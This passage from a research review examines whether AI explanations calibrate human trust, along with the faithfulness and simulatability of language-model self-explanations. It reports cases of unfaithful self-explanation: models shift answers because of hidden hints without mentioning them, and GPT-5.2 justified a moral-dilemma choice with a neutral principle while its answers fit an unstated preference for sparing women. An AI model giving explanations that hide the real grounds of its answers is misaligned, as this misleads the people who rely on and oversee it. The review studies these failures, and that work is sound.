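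This evidence is about performance, so it cannot show whether explanations changed anyone's trust. Comparing experiments that provided explanations with experiments that didn't is also less reliable than randomly assigning people to the two conditions, because the experiments differ in their tasks and models too.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust. The results varied widely between studies, and Atf and Lewis call the relationship weak in some places and moderate in others. They excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, but they list 30 of the 90 as having measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, so it isn't clear where all the figures came from.

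Most of the other studies used questionnaires, so the correlation mainly concerns people's attitudes. It would be positive even if explanations raised trust in both good and bad systems.

### Telling right advice from wrong

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured attitude, agreement and the ability to tell right advice from wrong in one experiment. In it, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another could also explore a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals. A third group got the same explanations through a scripted chat, and a fourth through a chat with a language model. A fifth group used a variant of the scripted chat and had similar results.

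In the table, RAIR is again the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice, and RSR is the share of right first answers that they kept despite wrong advice.

| What participants saw | Agreement rate | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Advice and dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Advice and scripted chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
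| Advice and language-model chat | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

People who received explanations agreed with the AI more often and gave up far more of their own right answers. Those who chatted with the language model kept only 11 percent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. The rise in RAIR was statistically significant only for the scripted chat, and the differences in final accuracy could be due to chance.

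The questionnaire answers barely reflected this. People who used the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the system as more understandable and predictable, but they did not report significantly more trust in general. The language-model group, which relied on the AI's wrong advice the most, also scored lowest on an objective measure of how well participants understood which features mattered. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which seeing an explanation leads people to overestimate how well they understand something.

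The form of an explanation can matter even when its content stays the same. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with AI advice that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw feature attributions as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written text. When the AI contradicted their first answer, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. The highlights had no clear effect.

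Across all four groups, people switched in 48 percent of disagreements when the AI was right and 34 percent when it was wrong, so they could distinguish good advice from bad to some degree. Among people with no experience of AI, however, those who read the text switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. People with experience who read the text were better at telling the two apart, switching 51 and 37 percent of the time. This contrast needs confirmation, because Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer other questions and compared these subgroups without a formal test.

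### Explanations from language models

A language model can justify almost any answer in fluent prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers to factual questions were to be right. When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them even more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

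The researchers then changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. Explanations now expressed doubt when that confidence was low. People's estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is one of the clearest cases in which changing an explanation calibrated people's stated trust. The improvement came from adding information about the model's confidence, much as in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, and it depends on that confidence being a good guide to accuracy.

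Zhang and colleagues had expected calibrated trust to help when people know something relevant that the AI does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 participants who had a financial incentive to decide well. Showing participants the AI's reasoning, whether brief or extensive, increased both their trust and their agreement with its recommendations. They also made less use of what only they knew, which they needed to decide when to overrule the AI.

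Professional evaluators may be persuaded in the same way. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with the AI's written reasons. The term "productive override" comes from this experiment and means correctly rejecting a persuasive but wrong recommendation.

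The consultancy Okoone summarised the results in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026). Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations agreed with it about 75 percent of the time, with or without its reasons, compared with 54 percent for those who saw no recommendations. Because nobody yet knew which proposals would succeed, the evaluators' decisions were compared with those of four experts. Recommendations alone brought the decisions closer to the experts', but adding reasons removed this benefit. The reasons made evaluators more willing to follow the AI when it advised rejection, so they turned down more proposals that the experts wanted to keep. Lane and colleagues wrote more cautiously that written reasons "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions".

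*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a placebo explanation works as well as a real one, as it should if explanations persuade by their mere presence. The judges were language models rather than people. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its SHAP scores into prose. The same two language models then read the explanations and estimated how far off each forecast was. The placebo was a text written about a different week.

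| Explanation shown to the language-model judges | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Placebo | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Real explanations clearly raised confidence, while the increase with placebos narrowly missed statistical significance. Confidence did not differ significantly between real and placebo explanations. This is consistent with the idea that the presence of text matters more than its content, but does not prove it.

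In another test, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the data behind some of the forecasts so that winter consumption looked too low and summer consumption too high. The judges flagged 30 percent of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no written explanation, but only 15 percent when they saw one. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the corrupted data, which made its forecasts seem sensible. The researchers think people might be even more easily reassured than these judges, but they did not test any people.

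### When checking costs less than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit, so these results may not mean that people are too lazy or gullible to use explanations. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its route, so people could check the answer by following the line and seeing whether it crossed a wall.

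Suppose, for example, that a right answer earns 10 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a participant would pay 4 cents to avoid the effort of solving a maze.

- Accepting every answer earns 8 cents per maze on average.
- Solving every maze is worth 10 − 4 = 6 cents.
- If tracing the highlighted route costs only half a cent, the participant can check every route and solve only the one maze in five where it fails. That is worth 10 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 8.7 cents, more than either alternative.
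- If the explanation is as hard to follow as the maze, checking is worth only 10 − 4 − 0.8 = 5.2 cents, and accepting every answer becomes the best policy.

Raising the reward for a right answer to 30 cents makes solving every maze worth more (26 cents) than accepting every answer (24 cents).

The results matched these predictions. Highlighted routes reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard, because that was when they saved people the most effort in checking the AI's answer. People over-relied more when explanations were harder to follow and less when bonuses were larger. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured over-reliance through behaviour, by counting how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

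Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that some earlier experiments had failed because the explanations did not make the AI's answers any easier to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos gives the example of a reading task in which the AI supplied a summary and an explanation of it. Working through the explanation was as hard as doing the task, so people unsurprisingly accepted the AI's answer.

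Spillner and colleagues' results fit part of this account. They hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87 percent of the participants who saw it failed to follow it. In all of those cases the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer, so participants had little to gain from reading the explanation. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

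Spending more effort on explanations does not always calibrate trust. In a study by He and colleagues, participants in the chat groups had to look at at least two kinds of explanation for each loan. People who saw only the advice took 22 minutes on average, compared with 52 for the scripted chat and 62 for the chat with a language model. The chat participants engaged with the explanations but became worse at resisting wrong advice. A SHAP score shows how much an applicant's income affected the prediction, but studying it longer does not show whether the applicant will repay the loan.

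### When people can verify the answer

Fok and Weld's central argument was that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They compared the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions may take an enormous search to find but are quick to check.

Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if its explanations let people verify its answers. In one example, Avery classifies images with 80 percent accuracy, Blake with 50 percent, and an AI with only 10 percent. If the AI's explanations let both people recognise its right answers with certainty, they can accept those and classify the other images themselves, without needing to judge how good the AI is in general. Avery's accuracy then rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent, and Blake's to 55 percent.

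Whether an explanation lets people verify an AI's answer depends on the question as well as the type of explanation. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopaedia that states this, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader learns what influenced the AI but still has to read the rest, which may end by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld note that verification can also be partial or one-sided. If an AI's route through a maze runs into a wall, the reader can tell that the AI made a mistake, but the maze may still have another way out.

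An explanation that does not verify the answer can still expose a bad reason, such as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom improves decisions, partly because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A model is also sometimes right for a reason that looks foolish, and the user may then reject a correct answer. Even a user who doesn't make that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

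To support their account, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in 24 of them did not allow verification. In 21 of these 24, people and AI together did not beat the better of the two alone. They did in the other three, but recommendations with confidence scores had been enough for that. People and AI together also beat the better of the two alone in all five results with verifiable explanations, which included the mazes, trivia questions and questions about Wikipedia articles.

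The split is suspiciously neat, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations were verifiable. They also gave Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which had only nine participants, its own row, just as they did for larger experiments. Still, the later studies of loans and student dropout matched the account's predictions. Both tasks involve predicting the future, so nothing in the data on a loan application, for example, can confirm the answer. The available data often can't confirm a medical diagnosis either, since confirming cancer takes a biopsy.

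Fok and Weld's claim is about performance, but trust can become better calibrated even when people can't verify a prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, a confidence score didn't let people verify anyone's income, but it helped them learn when the model was more likely to be right. That is an improvement by the strategy-graded standard Fok and Weld prefer, which judges how people decide to rely on a model rather than the outcome, even if their final decisions are no more accurate.

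### When the system shows where it tends to err

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried to tell people directly where a model was weak. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from a model that was right on 80 percent of the cases. The researchers trained a second, simpler model on the first one's successes and failures. They used it to sort people into groups by characteristics such as age and education, and calculated how often the first model had been right in each group. Participants saw messages such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%" next to the overall figure of 80 percent.

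The 272 participants fell into five groups, and each person judged 40 cases.

| Help from the AI | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. Their averages were slightly above the model's own 80 percent, although Behzad and colleagues did not test that difference. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, both groups had about twice the odds of following correct advice and about the same odds of following wrong advice.

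This supports the idea that information about a model's weak spots helps people calibrate their trust. It does not show that explaining those weak spots works better than a confidence score, since the two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Participants also did not see why the model tended to fail. They saw only a percentage, much like a confidence score, because the researchers feared that the second model's reasoning would overwhelm them. To test whether reasons help, a study would have to show some people the percentage alone and others the same percentage with the reasons.

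Both kinds of percentage also misled people when they were high for a wrong prediction. For the model's eight wrong predictions, Behzad and colleagues chose four cases with a suitably low percentage and four with a misleadingly high one. When the percentage was low, the odds of following the wrong advice fell by about 40 percent in the confidence group and 45 percent in the group that saw accuracy for similar people. When it was misleadingly high, the odds rose to 2.8 and 1.9 times those of people who saw only the prediction. The near-zero overall effect on following wrong advice therefore combined a benefit and a harm, and it depended on how many misleading cases the researchers had included.

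In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 radiologists, oncologists and other health professionals diagnosed breast ultrasound images with help from a model that was 81 percent accurate. They rated their trust in each suggestion and their agreement with it, and the researchers compared these ratings with diagnostic accuracy. High confidence scores from the model increased trust but also led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses. Low scores reduced trust and agreement, and the clinicians took longer to decide. The sample was small, and participants saw the versions of the system in a set order, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the differences.

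## Insight into a single prediction

An explanation that fails to calibrate trust may still teach people something about a model. A doctor learns something from the explanation of a single prediction if it lets her correctly answer a question about why the model made that prediction, and she could not have done so from the patient's record and the prediction alone. The most practical questions are about what would change the prediction, such as whether the model would still recommend a biopsy if the lump measured 8 millimetres instead of 14, or if the patient were 20 years younger.

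An explanation can be true and still not help a doctor understand why a model made a prediction. "The model recommends a biopsy because it estimates a high risk of cancer" just repeats the prediction. A printout of every number inside the network would be complete, but the doctor couldn't use it. Other explanations inform her about the patient instead of the model. Suppose a language model recommends a biopsy and mentions a calcium deposit that she had overlooked. Learning about the deposit may help her patient, but if it played no part in the model's answer, she still does not know why the model recommended the biopsy.

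### Faithfulness, plausibility, understanding and prediction

An explanation may be faithful to the model, seem plausible to its readers, make them feel that they understand the model, or help them predict what it will do on other inputs, which researchers call simulatability. Ratings of plausibility and understanding are easy to collect, but they are often not a good guide to faithfulness or simulatability.

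An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Like the program Lipton described, a network built by Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl learned from human players' remarks to explain an AI's moves in the video game Frogger. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), it produced sentences such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck". The network had learned which reasons human players give for a move, not how the AI chose it.

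Language models' self-explanations are so consistently plausible that their plausibility ratings barely differ. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), annotators rated the plausibility of 80 self-explanations from 1 to 3. The average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for versions trained to make their explanations more consistent with their decisions. Plausible arguments can also mislead. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Rankel and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions and found that a language model's arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people found it, and could even steer them towards implausible answers.

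An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If a heat map correctly shows that a model responded to a mark left by the hospital's scanner, the doctor may find this absurd, but it is what she most needs to know. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

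The feeling of understanding is just as unreliable. Rozenblit and Keil's work on the illusion of explanatory depth found that people think they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which participants felt that they understood an AI model after reading explanations but predicted its decisions poorly. MIT Technology Review reports that even experts have this problem. In an experiment, 11 AI professionals at Microsoft examined a model with two popular charting tools. Some could not describe what the charts showed, yet the charts made participants more willing to deploy the model, even when the researchers had manipulated the charts to make no sense.

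*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfulness, the feeling of understanding and simulatability are related. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The AI put a line in class A if one particular stretch contained a peak and in class B if it contained a valley. Since every line had many similar peaks and valleys, participants needed a heat map to find the stretch that mattered. Baer and colleagues shifted the heat map so that it covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the right stretch, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

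People with fully faithful heat maps correctly predicted 69 percent of the AI's answers, and those with 85 percent overlap predicted 62.5 percent. This difference could be due to chance. At 70 and 55 percent overlap, the scores were 54 and 52.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yet 37 percent of people with the least faithful heat maps agreed they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those with fully faithful ones.

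Even a fully faithful heat map did not guarantee simulatability, since 28 of the 51 people who were given one got fewer than 16 of the 20 answers right. The other 23 predicted well, but only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two found no pattern. Baer and colleagues treat these descriptions with caution because some people may have learned the rule without being able to describe it.

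Fluent prose does not guarantee simulatability either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model tried to predict another model's answers to questions about a text. It did better with a plain template that quoted the most influential sentence than with more fluent explanations.

### Hidden hints

Researchers cannot look up a language model's true reasons and compare them with its explanation. One test they can do instead is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and see whether the model switches to B. If it does, but its explanation does not mention the hint, the explanation has left out something that changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues used hidden cues in this way in 2023, and their work led to many similar tests.

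Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests become less informative as models improve. A hint might change 300 of an older model's 1,000 answers but only five of a newer model's, which leaves researchers with five explanations to check instead of 300. The newer model's other 995 explanations provide no evidence about faithfulness. Tests based on finding errors in a model's reasoning have the same weakness. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

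Hint tests still work on some smaller models. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) reports that, on questions with hints, models' explanations actively misled an observer who tried to predict their answers. But a hint test can catch only one omission at a time, and it does not measure how much an explanation gets right about the other influences on the answer.

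### The simulation test

A simulation test measures what an observer can do with an explanation:

1. The model reads a patient's record, gives an answer and explains it.
2. Researchers choose a slightly different record.
3. The observer sees the original record, the model's answer and the changed record, and predicts the model's answer to the changed record.
4. The observer makes the same prediction again with the explanation.
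5. Researchers run the model on the changed record and score both predictions.

For example, a model recommends a biopsy for a 14-millimetre lump with a jagged outline, and its explanation is that the outline was decisive and the size hardly mattered. The record is then changed so that the lump measures 8 millimetres but has the same outline. Without the explanation, the doctor might predict that the model will no longer recommend a biopsy, but the explanation leads her to predict that it will. If the model does recommend one, the explanation has corrected her prediction.

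Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed tests of this kind. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) worked out how to run them fairly. They tested observers on different inputs from those explained, because an explanation may reveal the model's answer to the input it explains. They compared observers' accuracy with and without explanations. They balanced cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so that observers could not succeed just by working out the correct answer. They also required a prediction for every input, so that a method could not score well by helping only with a few easy ones.

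They then tested five explanation methods on 32 students, who made 2,166 predictions about models that classified film reviews or estimated incomes. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. Showing a similar typical example raised their accuracy on changed inputs by almost 10 points. None of the other methods clearly helped, although the margins of error were wide. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it would help them.

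An explanation of a single prediction needs to indicate what the model would do if the input changed. In one example, a model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive rating likely. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet", students could not tell from the explanation how the model would rate the new sentence, because the explanation covered only sentences containing "bittersweet".

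Mayne and colleagues turned the comparison into a measure called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or 0.27, which means the explanation removed 27 percent of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is also eight points, but the gain is 0.80 because there were fewer errors to remove. A gain of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse. The gain becomes erratic when the observer is already nearly perfect without the explanation. If 96 of 100 predictions are right without it, one more correct prediction raises the gain by 0.25.

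### What self-explanations revealed about 18 models

Mayne and colleagues measured this gain for the self-explanations of 18 language models, including leading models of late 2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets. Six contained records of people, from which the models predicted, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. In these six, the changed input was another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. The seventh dataset consisted of moral dilemmas. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, and five language models acted as observers.

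Explanations improved the observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The normalized gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The table shows some of these results, and its last column gives the share of pairs where all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
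|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models, such as the first in the table, gave the least informative explanations. Among larger models, size made no consistent difference, and Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model, had the highest gain. Letting models reason for longer also made little difference. For the Qwen 3 models, the short explanations written for users were more informative than the full reasoning traces, which were over five times as long.

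Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers get the prediction wrong when given it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. Some of those observers might also have been wrong without the explanation, so it may not have caused every error.

In one highly misleading case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car should do if staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would therefore "follow the principle of not taking active measures". An observer who believes this will predict that the car stays on course whoever is in its path. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Its two choices fit a preference for sparing women, which the explanation had not mentioned.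 Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

Explanations also helped least on moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for predicting diabetes. For all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models, explanations of moral choices made the observers significantly less accurate. Gains were also small on a set of questions about social stereotypes, at 9 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* found gains of 1 to 10 percent on the same question set with three other models.

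Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to describe how they use features that matter to the task. In the breast cancer task, a difference in radiation therapy between two records made a highly misleading explanation 83 percent more likely. Differences in sex, race or age did not raise that likelihood in the income task, so the misleading explanations do not mean that the models were systematically hiding prejudice.

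### Whether a model knows its own reasons

Any sensible explanation might produce the gains, whether or not it reflects the model's own reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. If models have special knowledge of their own reasons, their self-explanations should help observers more than the replacements do.

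The models' own explanations produced a slightly larger gain than those of other models in all five model families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with those of other models. The difference ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the families. About nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the workings of the model being explained. Some of the other models' explanations may have been accurate by luck, since models that give the same answer may do so for the same reasons.

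One case illustrates the small advantage. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet's combined low pay, a junior post, age and education. In the changed record, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

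Borrowed explanations worked so well partly because observers without an explanation too often expected the model to change its answer. When the tested model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen 3 32B as an observer wrongly predicted a change 39 percent of the time without an explanation and 20 percent of the time with one. Its overall accuracy rose by 12 points. If the tested models kept their answer in about two-thirds of the pairs, this correction would account for the whole rise. An observer who learns that a model's answers are stable has learned something true, but an argument for the original answer might have the same effect without revealing any of the model's reasons. The two strongest observers wrongly predicted changes less often even without explanations, and their accuracy rose by only about 5 points.

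### Tests with people

The observers were language models, so these results do not show how much people would learn. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 students. The students saw a yes-or-no general-knowledge question with GPT-4's answer. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it.

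The students' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a normalized gain of about 5 percent of the possible improvement (0.02 / 0.386). That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance or practice. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanations thus increased the students' feeling of understanding far more than their ability to predict the model's output.

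The students' comments show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, so a student could infer how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether schools guarantee lunch. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they did not mention. Persuasive details sometimes misled students. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one student inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, although the comparison did not settle the question.

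When Hong and Roth used language models as judges, explanations appeared to help much more. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But unlike the students, the judges could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy from 48 to 81 percent, mostly because it guessed on 91 percent of questions instead of 57 percent. On the questions where it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 84 to 88 percent. Hase and Bansal had avoided this distortion by requiring a prediction every time. On questions with two possible answers, the language-model judge's predictions matched the students' only about 60 percent of the time.

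Language models can also predict another model's answers without using its explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested observers on cases where the model was wrong half the time. An observer who always gave the correct answer would match the model 50 percent of the time. Yet given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, language models matched it more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40 percent of the other model's errors, perhaps because the same cases tend to be difficult for different language models. Adding explanations usually changed few of their predictions.

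Replacing the names of the answers with labels such as "Class 1" keeps the observer from simply solving the task, but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another loophole. In their tests, an explanation that contained only the real name of the predicted class beat every genuine method of the same kind, because it revealed what the labels meant. The researchers recommend including such an explanation as a control, testing more cases where the model errs, and using several observers.

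Mayne and colleagues' measure subtracts what observers can predict without the explanation, which removes much of this problem. But it still measures how much language models can learn from an explanation, and Hong and Roth's small study gives little reason to expect people to learn as much.

### The choice of changed inputs

The same explanations can score well or badly depending on which changed inputs researchers test them on. In Hong and Roth's test with students, accuracy rose from 76 to 82 percent on follow-up questions that added facts to the original question, but fell from 56 to 54 percent on questions written by the language model GPT-3.5. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain for Qwen 3 32B shrank as they allowed more features to differ between the two records.

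Some changes to a question test knowledge that no explanation could be expected to supply. In an example from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird weighs more than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer can understand the explanation perfectly and still not know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

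Mayne and colleagues reply that drawing on real records and limiting the number of changes keeps the questions realistic and relevant. That works for data in tables, but for ordinary text, a person or a language model still has to write the changed questions. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the questions were of the same kind.

### Right predictions from false reasons

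An observer can correctly predict a model's output from a false explanation. Suppose a model recommends biopsies because of the scanner's mark, but its explanation cites the size of the lump. The hospital uses that scanner mainly for patients with large lumps, so in 90 out of 100 changed records, the mark and the size lead to the same recommendation. An observer who believes the explanation will predict those 90 correctly. If the observer was right in 70 without the explanation, the gain is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67, higher than for any model Mayne and colleagues tested. Real records make this problem worse because they preserve the link between the mark and the size.

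Researchers can expose the false reason by choosing inputs for which the rival reasons predict different answers, such as a small lump with the mark. Swapping the sexes in the moral dilemma separated a rule against active measures from a preference for sparing women, which had both predicted the same answer to the original question. But someone has to think of the rival reason first, so a high score is evidence that an explanation is faithful, not proof. Hong and Roth express the same reservation about their own results.

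As long as the doctor works with the same kinds of patients and equipment, she only needs correct predictions and can ignore whether the reasons are true. But if the hospital begins using the scanner for everyone, the explanation will start to mislead her.

### Answers that vary between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that common tests of faithfulness do not suit language models. A model asked the same question twice may give different answers and different explanations. Removing a comma or asking for an explanation can also change its answer. An observer may therefore predict the model's answer wrongly even though the explanation was faithful to the original decision, because the model would not have repeated that decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to tests that delete words from the input, since a language model may use its general knowledge to give the same answer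 anyway.

Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to measure how much random variation matters. An ideal observer who always predicts the model's most common answer would score 78 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were 36 and 35 percent. Randomness thus explains about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. Rewording the instructions for Qwen 3 32B in three ways made little difference, with gains between 26 and 30 percent. A perfectly faithful explanation would include the fact that the answer could have been different, but Mayne and colleagues never saw one that did.

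*From Plausible to Actionable* raises the more basic objection that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers, so their explanations are unlikely to be genuine introspection. The advantage of self-explanations over borrowed ones is evidence against this, but the advantage is small, so the objection is still fairly strong. The advantage might come partly from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out their reasoning first, had an advantage too.

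Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action. For example, a model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. But they also hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so explanations would still need to be tested for faithfulness.

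## Insight into the inside of the model

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose a hospital tests models A and B on 1,000 patient records, and both recommend biopsies for the same patients. Model A responds to a lump's jagged outline, while model B responds to a mark left by one scanner, which the hospital used only for patients with such lumps. The hospital cannot discover this difference from the models' answers, but it might by examining their internals.

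Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) proved in *Pando* that internal evidence can raise someone's accuracy in predicting a model's answers by at most √(I/2). Here I is the mutual information between the internal evidence and the model's answer, in natural-logarithm units, given what the person already knows from the new record, the model's earlier answers and its own explanation. If every new record has both the outline and the mark, A and B agree, so I is zero and looking inside adds nothing. If every new record has the mark without the outline, someone who thinks A and B equally likely can only guess. Internal evidence that shows which model it is then makes I equal to ln 2, or 0.69. The limit is therefore √0.35, or 59 percentage points, while the actual gain is 50 points, from 50 to 100 percent.

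A doctor can ignore the difference between A and B until her patients or scanners change. An auditor usually can't, because an audit has to cover untested situations. A developer has to find the cause of a fault to repair it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to treat an English-speaking user as Russian. A tool that puts a model's internal activity into words revealed this and led the developers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

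If anyone suspected the mark, the hospital could also tell A from B without looking inside the model, by erasing the mark from some scans and running the model again. Internal evidence is most useful when it suggests a cause nobody had thought of, or when nobody can construct the input that would settle the question.

### Features and circuits

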